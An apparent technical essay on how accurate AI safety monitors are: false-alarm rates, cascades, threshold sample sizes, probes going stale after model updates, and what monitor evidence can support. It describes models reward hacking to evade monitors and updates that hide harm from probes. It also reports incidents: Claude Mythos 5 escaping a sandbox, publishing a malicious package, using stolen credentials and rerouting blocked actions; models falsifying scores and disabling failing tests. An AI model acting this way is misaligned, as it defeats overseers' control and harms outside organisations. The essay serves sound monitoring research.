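Nobody knows how often language models misbehave in ways that monitors miss, so b is always partly a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions, uses 8%, an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, as the closest available stand-in. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. At the 8% rate, a monitor that just met this standard would have a false alarm rate of about 2.8%. If only 10 tasks in a million were harmful, about 1 in 3,700 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

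Serious misbehaviour seems to be much rarer than 8% in real use. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had run a text monitor for five months on tens of millions of its own coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. A false alarm rate of 0.1% across that many sessions would have produced tens of thousands of alerts.

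A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless inputs it screens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security. If such questions make up 1% of a product's harmless prompts, the overall rate is about 0.8%. If they make up half, as they might in a product sold to security firms, the rate is 3.7%.

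### What a second check changes

A cascade can make a poor alarm usable. Suppose the second monitor in the million-task example has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It confirms about 8 of the 9 true alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so 45% of the final alarms are correct.

Independence is a strong assumption. The number of remaining false alarms depends on how often the second monitor flags harmless cases that the first has already flagged, and those are probably the most suspicious-looking harmless cases. If it flags 30% of them instead of 1%, 300 false alarms remain, and fewer than 3% of the final alarms are correct. Similarity between the monitors can help with the harmful cases, though. If the same attacks are easy for both to detect, the second will also flag more than 90% of the attacks the first catches.

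Two monitors can easily share errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a text monitor, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of the harmless security questions, so it had trouble with the same kind of prompt as the probe. Suppose again that 1% of harmless prompts are security questions, and that the two monitors' errors are independent within each kind of prompt. Both monitors will then flag 115 harmless prompts in a million, about three and a half times the 33 we would get by multiplying their overall false alarm rates. The number is higher because most of the shared false alarms come from the security questions.

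Developers can measure this rather than assume it. In the month of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues recorded, the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Some of those it still flagged were presumably real attacks, but the paper doesn't estimate how many. They also found that the probe's errors overlapped relatively little with the classifier's, but that finding comes from attempted attacks, so it reveals little about shared false alarms.

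Additional stages can reduce false alarms further. After its probes and model-based reviewer, OpenAI adds an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. An investigator that collects new evidence should repeat fewer of the probe's mistakes than a second classifier reading the same conversation.

### False alarms over a whole task

When a monitor scores every step of an agent's task, false alarms add up as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. If a task has n steps, each with false alarm rate p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

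1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of 5% per step, the rate for a whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with ten steps and 64% with twenty. To keep the rate for ten-step tasks at 5%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

The steps of a task usually resemble each other, so their false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Gao points out that, without assuming independence, the rate per task can be anywhere from p to n × p, capped at 100%. Suppose 1,000 harmless tasks of ten steps each produce 500 false alarms, which is 5% of all steps. If the monitor flags every step of 50 unusual tasks and nothing else, 5% of tasks have a false alarm. If no task has more than one alarm, 50% do. The rate per step is 5% in both cases, so the developer can't work out the rate per task from it, however many steps they measure.

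The developer should therefore measure the false alarm rate over whatever unit the alarm stops or sends for review. If one alarm halts a task, this is the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm. If people review flagged steps separately, it is the rate per step. If the system automatically retries failed tasks, all the attempts at a task may count as one unit.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use whole labelled examples to set the threshold, and count a false alarm if any step of a safe response or conversation crosses it. This accounts for any dependence between steps without modelling it. In their tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits.

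The detection rate still depended on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% for a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, but stayed below 80% for a general-purpose classifier tested on a different set of conversations. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced an external checking model with the probabilities that the monitored model assigned to its own tokens, which requires almost no extra computation. This lowered the detection rate from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate of around 30%.

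A monitor can wait for several suspicious steps before raising an alarm. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a rule that flags an agent's run if a language model judges any one action malicious or three actions suspicious. The three-action part of the rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm on the test data, but two correct detections and five false alarms on the validation data. The benefit of such a rule evidently depends on the mix of tasks.

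### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To choose a threshold, a developer can run the monitor on m harmless cases, set the threshold at the highest score, and raise an alarm only for scores above it. None of the m cases then causes a false alarm, but the false alarm rate on new harmless cases could still be too high if the sample was small and happened to contain only low scores.

Call the highest acceptable false alarm rate α, and consider the score that a share α of all harmless cases would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases scored below this level. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

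(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| Allowed false alarm rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

When the allowed rate is low, the minimum number of cases is roughly 3 divided by that rate. With only the minimum, the developer has to use the highest score as the threshold. With more cases, the threshold can be lower. For example, if the allowed rate is 10%, 100 cases are enough to use the fifth-highest score.

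A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. One method that Schirmer and colleagues test keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, over the samples that a developer might have drawn. For a 5% limit, 19 harmless cases are enough. But if the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. This method is therefore a poor choice when the developer will set the threshold once and depend on it.

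The same arithmetic applies to a monitor whose threshold someone else has set. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service and found no false alarms in three categories of harm, with 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each. For 115 cases, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 2.6% on the false-alarm rate. *SITO* gives 3.2%, which matches a more cautious two-sided interval, and calculates that at that rate only one alarm in five would be correct if 1% of traffic were harmful. So even if a monitor raises no false alarms in about a hundred harmless test cases, most of its alarms in use could still be false.

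The formula works only if the cases are independent and come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will run on. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent cases. The calculation also uses no harmful cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the monitor detects harm, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would pass.

### An audit of four settings

Gao's audit from October 2026 applies these requirements to monitors in four settings:

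- High-stakes conversations: the monitor picks these out in McKenzie and colleagues' data.
- Refusals: it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- Planted instructions: an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B has just read a tool's output containing malicious instructions, and the monitor predicts whether it will carry them out.
- Browser tasks: an agent uses customer-management software, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

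In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only text with one that used text and activations. The text monitors used the words in the prompt and, in all but the first setting, forecasts from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Gao set thresholds to keep the false alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them to separate test data. In the table, the first number in each pair is for text alone and the second is for text and activations.

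| Setting | Harmless cases used to set thresholds | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | Detection at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.940 / 0.957 | 37.8% / 64.2% | 66.6% / 74.2% | 5.0% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.899 / 0.935 | 61.3% / 71.9% | 74.1% / 78.2% | 11.8% / 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.786 / 0.799 | 5.3% / 2.6% | 57.9% / 57.9% | 20.0% / 20.0% |
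| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.850 / 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two cases. For high-stakes conversations, they raised the detection rate at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points, although the AUROC rose by less than 0.02. But the text monitor for these conversations used only words, so the result doesn't show that activations would improve on a good language model reading the same conversations. The gain at the 10% setting was small enough to be due to chance.

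The evidence on refusals is stronger because the text monitor was better and the sample was larger. Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that had not, activations still added 8 points at the 5% limit and 3 at the 10% limit. Even so, no monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits.

The refusal data also include a case where the AUROC fell but the alarm improved. Gao trained a version of the activation monitor to rank cases well only where the false alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm. The experiment was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit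 reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 on the browser tasks, but Gao could not set a threshold for it. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. The test runs contained 2,237 browser actions, but many actions can come from few independent tasks.

The most striking failure involved the planted instructions. One version of the activation monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instructions at least once. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt crossed the threshold. The threshold therefore had to be above the highest harmless score in nearly every case, which also put it above the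 score of every unsafe attempt.

Counting all ten attempts at each case explains part of this failure. When Gao recalculated the results using only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 using all ten. The samples are too small for precise estimates. Even zero detections in 38 cases are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance. The monitored agent was also a small model, and Gao read activations from only one of its layers. The result shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, but not how often this happens with larger models.

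At the 10% setting, the monitors raised far too many false alarms. The main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%), and the other two flagged 15 (20.0%). The text monitor did no better, so the problem was not specific to activations. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the main activation monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms. Both sets used the same benchmark, agent and kind of attack, but their user tasks differed, which was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold.

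The monitors' results also varied by type of task. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, the only type of task in which any of the monitors caught an unsafe case.

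## Whether a monitor still works after the model changes

Gao's thresholds failed on new tasks even though the agent had not changed. In practice, developers also fine-tune the model, compress it to save memory or replace it with a new version, and they may leave the old monitor in place. Staleness is the loss of accuracy when an unchanged monitor is used on a changed model. It can happen even if users' requests stay the same, whereas Gemini's probes failed on long prompts because the inputs had changed.

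### How a rotated direction escapes a probe

Suppose each request's activation is a pair of numbers. Harmless requests are normally distributed around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along (1, 0) scores each request by its first number. With a threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones.

Fine-tuning then rotates the direction for harm by an angle θ, which moves the centre of the harmful requests to (3 cos θ, 3 sin θ). The probe still uses only the first number, so the harmful requests' average score falls to 3 cos θ.

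| Rotation | Average score of harmful requests | AUROC | Detection rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

After the rotation, harmful requests are still as far from harmless ones as before, so a new probe would work as well as the old one used to. The harmless requests haven't moved, so the old probe's false alarm rate is still 1%, and a developer who watched only false alarms would not notice the change.

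An update can also shift every score by the same amount without changing the direction. The AUROC then stays the same because the cases keep the same ranking. But at the old threshold, raising every score by 1 increases the false alarm rate from 1% to 9%, and lowering every score by 1 reduces the detection rate from 75% to 37%.

### Which updates broke which probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tested frozen linear probes on updated versions of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Some of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. The others used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised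 model. The tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 cases.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

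Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These figures include both fine-tuning and quantisation. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 drops this large, so the rate for personal information under fine-tuning alone was over 80%.

Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have altered what those probes read. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC after safety training. The probes for refusal were comparatively stable even when the fine-tuning concerned refusal. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of the new training alone which monitors will break.

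Duan also compared probes on the user's prompt with probes on the model's response in 12 cases. The response probes lost 0.082 AUROC, and the prompt probes lost 0.030. The sample is small, but the difference matters for detecting misbehaviour, which requires monitoring what the model does.

Duan trained a second model to predict failures from information available before an update, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When an entire type of update, monitored property or language model was missing from its training data, its predicted ranking of the losses correlated at 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual ranking. Simple averages of similar cases reached 0.58 to 0.64, and the second model's advantage over them almost disappeared for an unfamiliar language model. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to recheck first, but not as a substitute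 for rechecking them.

### What survives fine-tuning

When a probe performs worse after a model is updated, the updated model usually still contains the information the probe relied on. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through both models and learns a matrix that turns each new activation into an estimate of the old one. The original probe then takes this estimate as input. In the two-number example, the matrix would rotate the activations back by θ. This realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, and usually much more. For personal information, the best realigned probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

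Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They studied model organisms, including some with backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept even if each neuron keeps its function. Suppose one neuron adds multiples of (1, 0) to the residual stream and another adds multiples of (0, 1). Before fine-tuning, harmful requests activate the first neuron at strength 3 and don't activate the second. Afterwards, the strengths are 1.5 and 2.6. Each neuron still adds multiples of the same vector, but the direction for harm has rotated by 60°, and a probe trained on the old direction gives half its previous score. If real models work this way, a monitor built on neurons could keep the same neurons after an update and only adjust how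 much weight it gives each one. Testing this would require running such a monitor, unchanged, on the updated model.

### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

Duan judged staleness by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept both the probe and its threshold fixed. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, and applied both to the next published version of the model. Some of the 16 updates they tested turned a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

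The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and more than halved in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. The table shows six of the comparisons.

| Update | New false alarm rate as a multiple of the old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to assistant | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
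| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first assistant training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B assistant to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second stage of assistant training | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Qwen2 7B assistant to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

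The last row is the most worrying because the probe missed most harmful prompts after the update, even though false alarms almost vanished. The update also changed how the model handles long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

Surprisingly, Duan found large losses in AUROC after light fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found almost none after much bigger updates. Differences between their probes may explain this. Duan's probes read one token and were trained on about 600 examples each, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens, were trained on 3,200 examples and used the layer that had worked best before the update.

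How far a direction has rotated isn't a reliable sign of whether a probe still works. Shire and Kim cite work by Tsatsos in which the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor guide to this. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same rotation can harm a probe more or less than it does in the two-number example.

### Training against a monitor

None of these updates was meant to affect the monitor. But a developer whose monitor can detect reward hacking has an obvious reason to penalise the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

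*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested training models against two kinds of monitor, probes and a language model judge. With both, the models consistently learned to reward hack. Models trained against the judge were only slightly better at the task than before training, and those trained against probes were slightly worse. The models had learned to respond in ways that specifically reduced the monitors' accuracy. Simulated monitors that were less accurate overall but made errors at random gave better results.

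An example with invented numbers illustrates why random errors do less harm. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, while a hack always earns 1 but loses it if the monitor raises an alarm.

- If a probe catches 90% of the usual hacks, hacking earns 0.1 on average and honesty pays better.
- If the model finds a kind of hack that the probe catches only 40% of the time, hacking earns 0.6 and training reinforces it.
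- If a monitor catches a random 80% of hacks of every kind, hacking earns 0.2 and the model can't improve on that by hacking differently.

After such training, the probe may detect nothing because the model has stopped hacking or because it now hacks in ways the probe misses. The detection rate from earlier tests therefore no longer applies. For the same reason, it matters whether OpenAI graded Astra's chain of thought. A signal contaminated by training could also mislead investigators after an incident. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

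Developers therefore have good reason to keep some monitors out of training and use them to check the result. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Shire and Kim cite a study in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade, whenever a trigger was present, even monitors it had not been trained against. They also cite evidence that under reinforcement learning, monitors that score individual tokens were highly vulnerable, while probes that use attention or take a maximum remained effective.

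A monitor can influence training even without an explicit penalty. Goodfire proposes pausing runs when a probe detects a hack. If the paused attempt earns no reward, the effect is much like a penalty, because only undetected hacks earn reward. Repairing the tasks that reward cheating is safer, because a repaired task no longer rewards any version of the hack. But training still somewhat favors cheating that the probe misses, because the unrepaired tasks will tend to be those where this cheating occurs.

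### Training that changes the J-space

Training can also change what a monitor reads, even when the monitor isn't used in training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, a method for improving a model's behaviour by changing the contents of its J-space. If a model reasons with words it is ready to say, teaching it what to say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment.

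The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start each one, and stopped it at a random turn. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and told it to apply them to the task. They removed the principles from the examples and trained the model on the answers alone. In one example, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and it wrote in its answer that this was deceptive.

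The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write the progress report. In the other, the model played a professional with secret instructions to deceive users. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-lens readings before the model answered. To test whether these words affected the answers, the researchers ablated their J-lens vectors in the model both before and after training. The table gives average dishonesty scores, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

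| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, with ablation | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bug, ablation removed almost all of the improvement. On the secret instructions, ablation also made the original model less honest, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement there doesn't seem to depend on the ablated words.

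At least on the first test, the new words in the readings, such as "honest", influenced what the model did, which is good news for monitoring. But a monitor built for the old model may need recalibrating. If it counts how often "fake" is among the top ten words, newly prominent words such as "ethical" could push "fake" off the list even if the model represents it just as strongly.

A more serious concern is that the method could also work with dishonest reflections. If a developer trained a model on reflections that excused its conduct, its J-lens readings might show innocent words while its behaviour stayed the same. The experiments don't test this. The researchers trained exactly what the lens measures, which is what the model is ready to say, although they didn't reward particular readings and so gave the model no direct incentive to produce misleading ones. After such training, an innocent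 reading is weaker evidence of good behaviour until researchers have compared it with the model's actions or with a monitor that doesn't rely on the same words.

### Checks at each update

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantisation. A new system prompt or conversation format also calls for a check, because it changes the model's input. In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, either the system prompt or the conversation format had changed along with the weights.

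The simplest check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many cross the monitor's threshold. A set of 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each totals 200,000 tokens, less than a quarter of one average long prompt in the Gemini tests. However, at a 1% false alarm rate, only about ten prompts will cross the threshold, so the count is noisy.

Shire and Kim instead estimate the false alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assuming a normal distribution. In the two-number example, the threshold of 2.33 is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the new mean, and the estimated rate rises from 1% to about 6%. In tests across many layers, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the real rate had doubled or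 halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2%. The check correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

If the false alarm rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold using the new scores for the same prompts. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report trying this, the average false alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A developer who realigns the activations for a probe should still reset its threshold. After realignment with one type of matrix, the false alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another type it was off by that much in 13 of 27.

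The stored prompts need protection from tampering, because the threshold depends on only a few of them. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Harmless prompts can't reveal a loss of detection like the one in the rotation example, so the developer also needs harmful prompts. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and used it to try to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without being caught by the AUROC rule or the estimated false alarm rate. Testing with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed every successful attack. However,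 they designed this check after seeing the attack, and the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

To recheck a monitor for harmful requests, the developer can reuse the old labelled examples, because a request for a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it. These examples can test the old probe and, if necessary, train a new one. A monitor for the model's own misbehaviour takes more work to recheck, because the new model may act differently on the same task. Someone has to run the tasks again and label the new behaviour, and if the new model rarely misbehaves, there may be too few cases of misbehaviour to measure a detection rate.

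Recomputing the J-lens for a changed model takes little compute, but an NLA would probably need further training, which takes much more.

These checks cover only problems that a developer already monitors. Developers can look for others with model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model. Anthropic likens it to the tools that let a programmer review only the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. In earlier work, researchers used it to find hidden backdoors and unwanted behaviours that appeared during fine-tuning. It can show a developer where a new monitor is needed, but someone still has to build that monitor and measure its detection and false alarm rates.

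## What must be shown before a safety decision rests on a monitor

Checks at each update can establish how accurate a monitor currently is, but how accurate it needs to be depends on what the developer does with the result. A false lead wastes an investigator's afternoon, whereas a company that releases a model because its monitors flagged nothing may not learn that they were wrong until the model has done harm.

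The table orders five uses by how much depends on the monitor. Each use needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Use | Costlier mistake | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for investigators | A false lead that nobody checks | A second method that could prove the reading wrong |
| Choosing what people review | Harmful cases that never reach a reviewer | More harmful cases found than with the best text monitor, for the same reviewing time |
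| Automatic block | False alarms, which stop real work, and misses if no other safeguard is running | Both error rates on live traffic, tests against people trying to evade the monitor, and a recheck after every update |
| Support for a release decision | False reassurance | Blind tests on models with known faults, enough independent cases, and review by outsiders with access |
| Main defence | Any miss | Good results against a model or attacker that adapts, since nothing else will catch what gets through |

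### Leads, reviews and blocks

Investigators need very little evidence to pursue a lead, provided that they treat it as unproven. The descriptions that mentioned Russian in the Opus 4.6 audit could have been nonsense, but the auditors could check them by searching the training data. A lead that nobody can check is dangerous because people may accept a plausible sentence about a model's state as the explanation.

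A fairly poor monitor can also help people decide what to review. Suppose a company's staff can read 200 of 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 20 of the 100,000 are harmful. If they pick sessions at random, they will find one harmful session about every 25 days. If they read the 200 sessions with the highest monitor scores, and those include half of the harmful ones, they will find ten a day, even though 95% of what they read is harmless.

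If an internal monitor's 200 highest-scoring sessions include ten harmful ones, but a text monitor's top 200 include the same ten, the internal monitor has added nothing. The developer has to compare the two lists and count the harmful sessions that only the internal monitor ranked highly. Staff also need a way to find out about harmful sessions the monitor misses. A random sample of 200 low-scoring sessions would usually contain no harmful ones, so it helps to plant known harmful sessions in the traffic and count how many reach a reviewer.

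An automatic block is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the work it interrupts. If q is the share of alarms that are correct, H the average cost of a harmful action and C the cost of stopping a harmless task, blocking pays when

qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (C + H).

With C at $20 and H at $10,000, the break-even point is 20 / 10,020, or 0.2%. Blocking can therefore make sense even if 99% of the monitor's alarms are false. But the formula leaves out how people react. If a monitor mostly stops legitimate work, they will switch it off, perhaps where it is needed.

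In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. When only the models' own actions were counted, the probe scores flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and a single flagged turn can end a session. But Anthropic doesn't run these classifiers in cybersecurity exercises, because they flag so much of the intended work.

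The developer also has to plan for what a model does after it is blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier can block individual actions. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, the classifier blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of a second model's and only 7% of a third's. The third figure may be so low because that model's attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

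### What a release decision adds

A developer can use a monitor's result to delay a release or to justify one. Delaying a release needs much less proof, because if the monitor wrongly suggests that the model has a hidden aim, the developer only loses some time. If the monitor finds nothing, the developer counts this in the model's favour, and the result is wrong, customers get a faulty model.

Blind tests are the best available check on such reassurance. The auditors receive several models without knowing which have a fault, or whether any do. Blinding matters especially for internal readings because they are open to interpretation. When Opus 4.6 falsified a score, its J-lens reading contained "realistic", and someone who already knew about the falsification could easily take that word as a sign of deceit. Including some models without faults also shows how often the auditors see faults that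 aren't there.

A few successes can suggest that a method beats guessing, but they don't show that it is reliable. Suppose auditors have to say which model in each of five pairs has a hidden aim, and they get all five right. Guessing would achieve this only 3% of the time, so their method probably works to some extent. But a method that is right 55% of the time would also get all five right about 5% of the time.

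Before any such test, the developer should write down what it will do in response to each result. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it built a simulated hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic writes that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The interpretability analyses had correctly indicated a problem but not how large it was. Such a finding is hard to act on unless the company has already decided what would be bad enough to delay a release.

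A monitor is the main defence when every miss leads to harm. At a detection rate of 95%, five of every hundred attempts succeed, so an attacker who can retry will eventually succeed. The rate would also have to hold for a model that had learned to avoid the monitor, and developers have the least evidence about that case.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's risk documents

Companies sometimes justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports are similar but conclude with a level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run of the format, covering the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not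 fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument about sabotage first on what earlier models and training incentives would lead one to expect, and then on the alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Another Anthropic risk document makes the same two claims and adds that the model could not have undermined the assessment. The evidence for this third claim includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to hide messages in text, exercises with model organisms, and interpretability, which is listed last and labeled "exploratory".

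Internal evidence had a modest role in the argument. It was one of several kinds of evidence that helped to justify trust in the behavioural tests. This role is sensible because the argument would be weaker without the internal evidence, but the other evidence would still support it.

In April, Anthropic published a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected the document to clarify that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. This matters because another stage may drop cases that the tested component would catch.

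Internal readings also made the behavioural results for Mythos Preview harder to interpret. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the readings suggested the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. This is a reason for caution, and a developer can reasonably act on it without knowing the exact rate.

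Anthropic's next risk report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, also points out an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed that gap, so a developer also has to verify that the monitor is running, and on which traffic.

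In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's report disclosed a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming, that the company had no obligation to reveal. He took the report as mildly good news, assuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Readers of a company's own report can't check that assumption, which is the main argument for giving outsiders access.

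### Reading a model's internals after an incident

The worst incident in Anthropic's September assessment involved Claude Mythos 5. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Over many hours, the model obtained an email address, registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to get into a security company's database.

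Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic took this to mean that the model believed it. By September, Anthropic thought the model's own statements did not justify such a strong claim, and looked for evidence inside the model.

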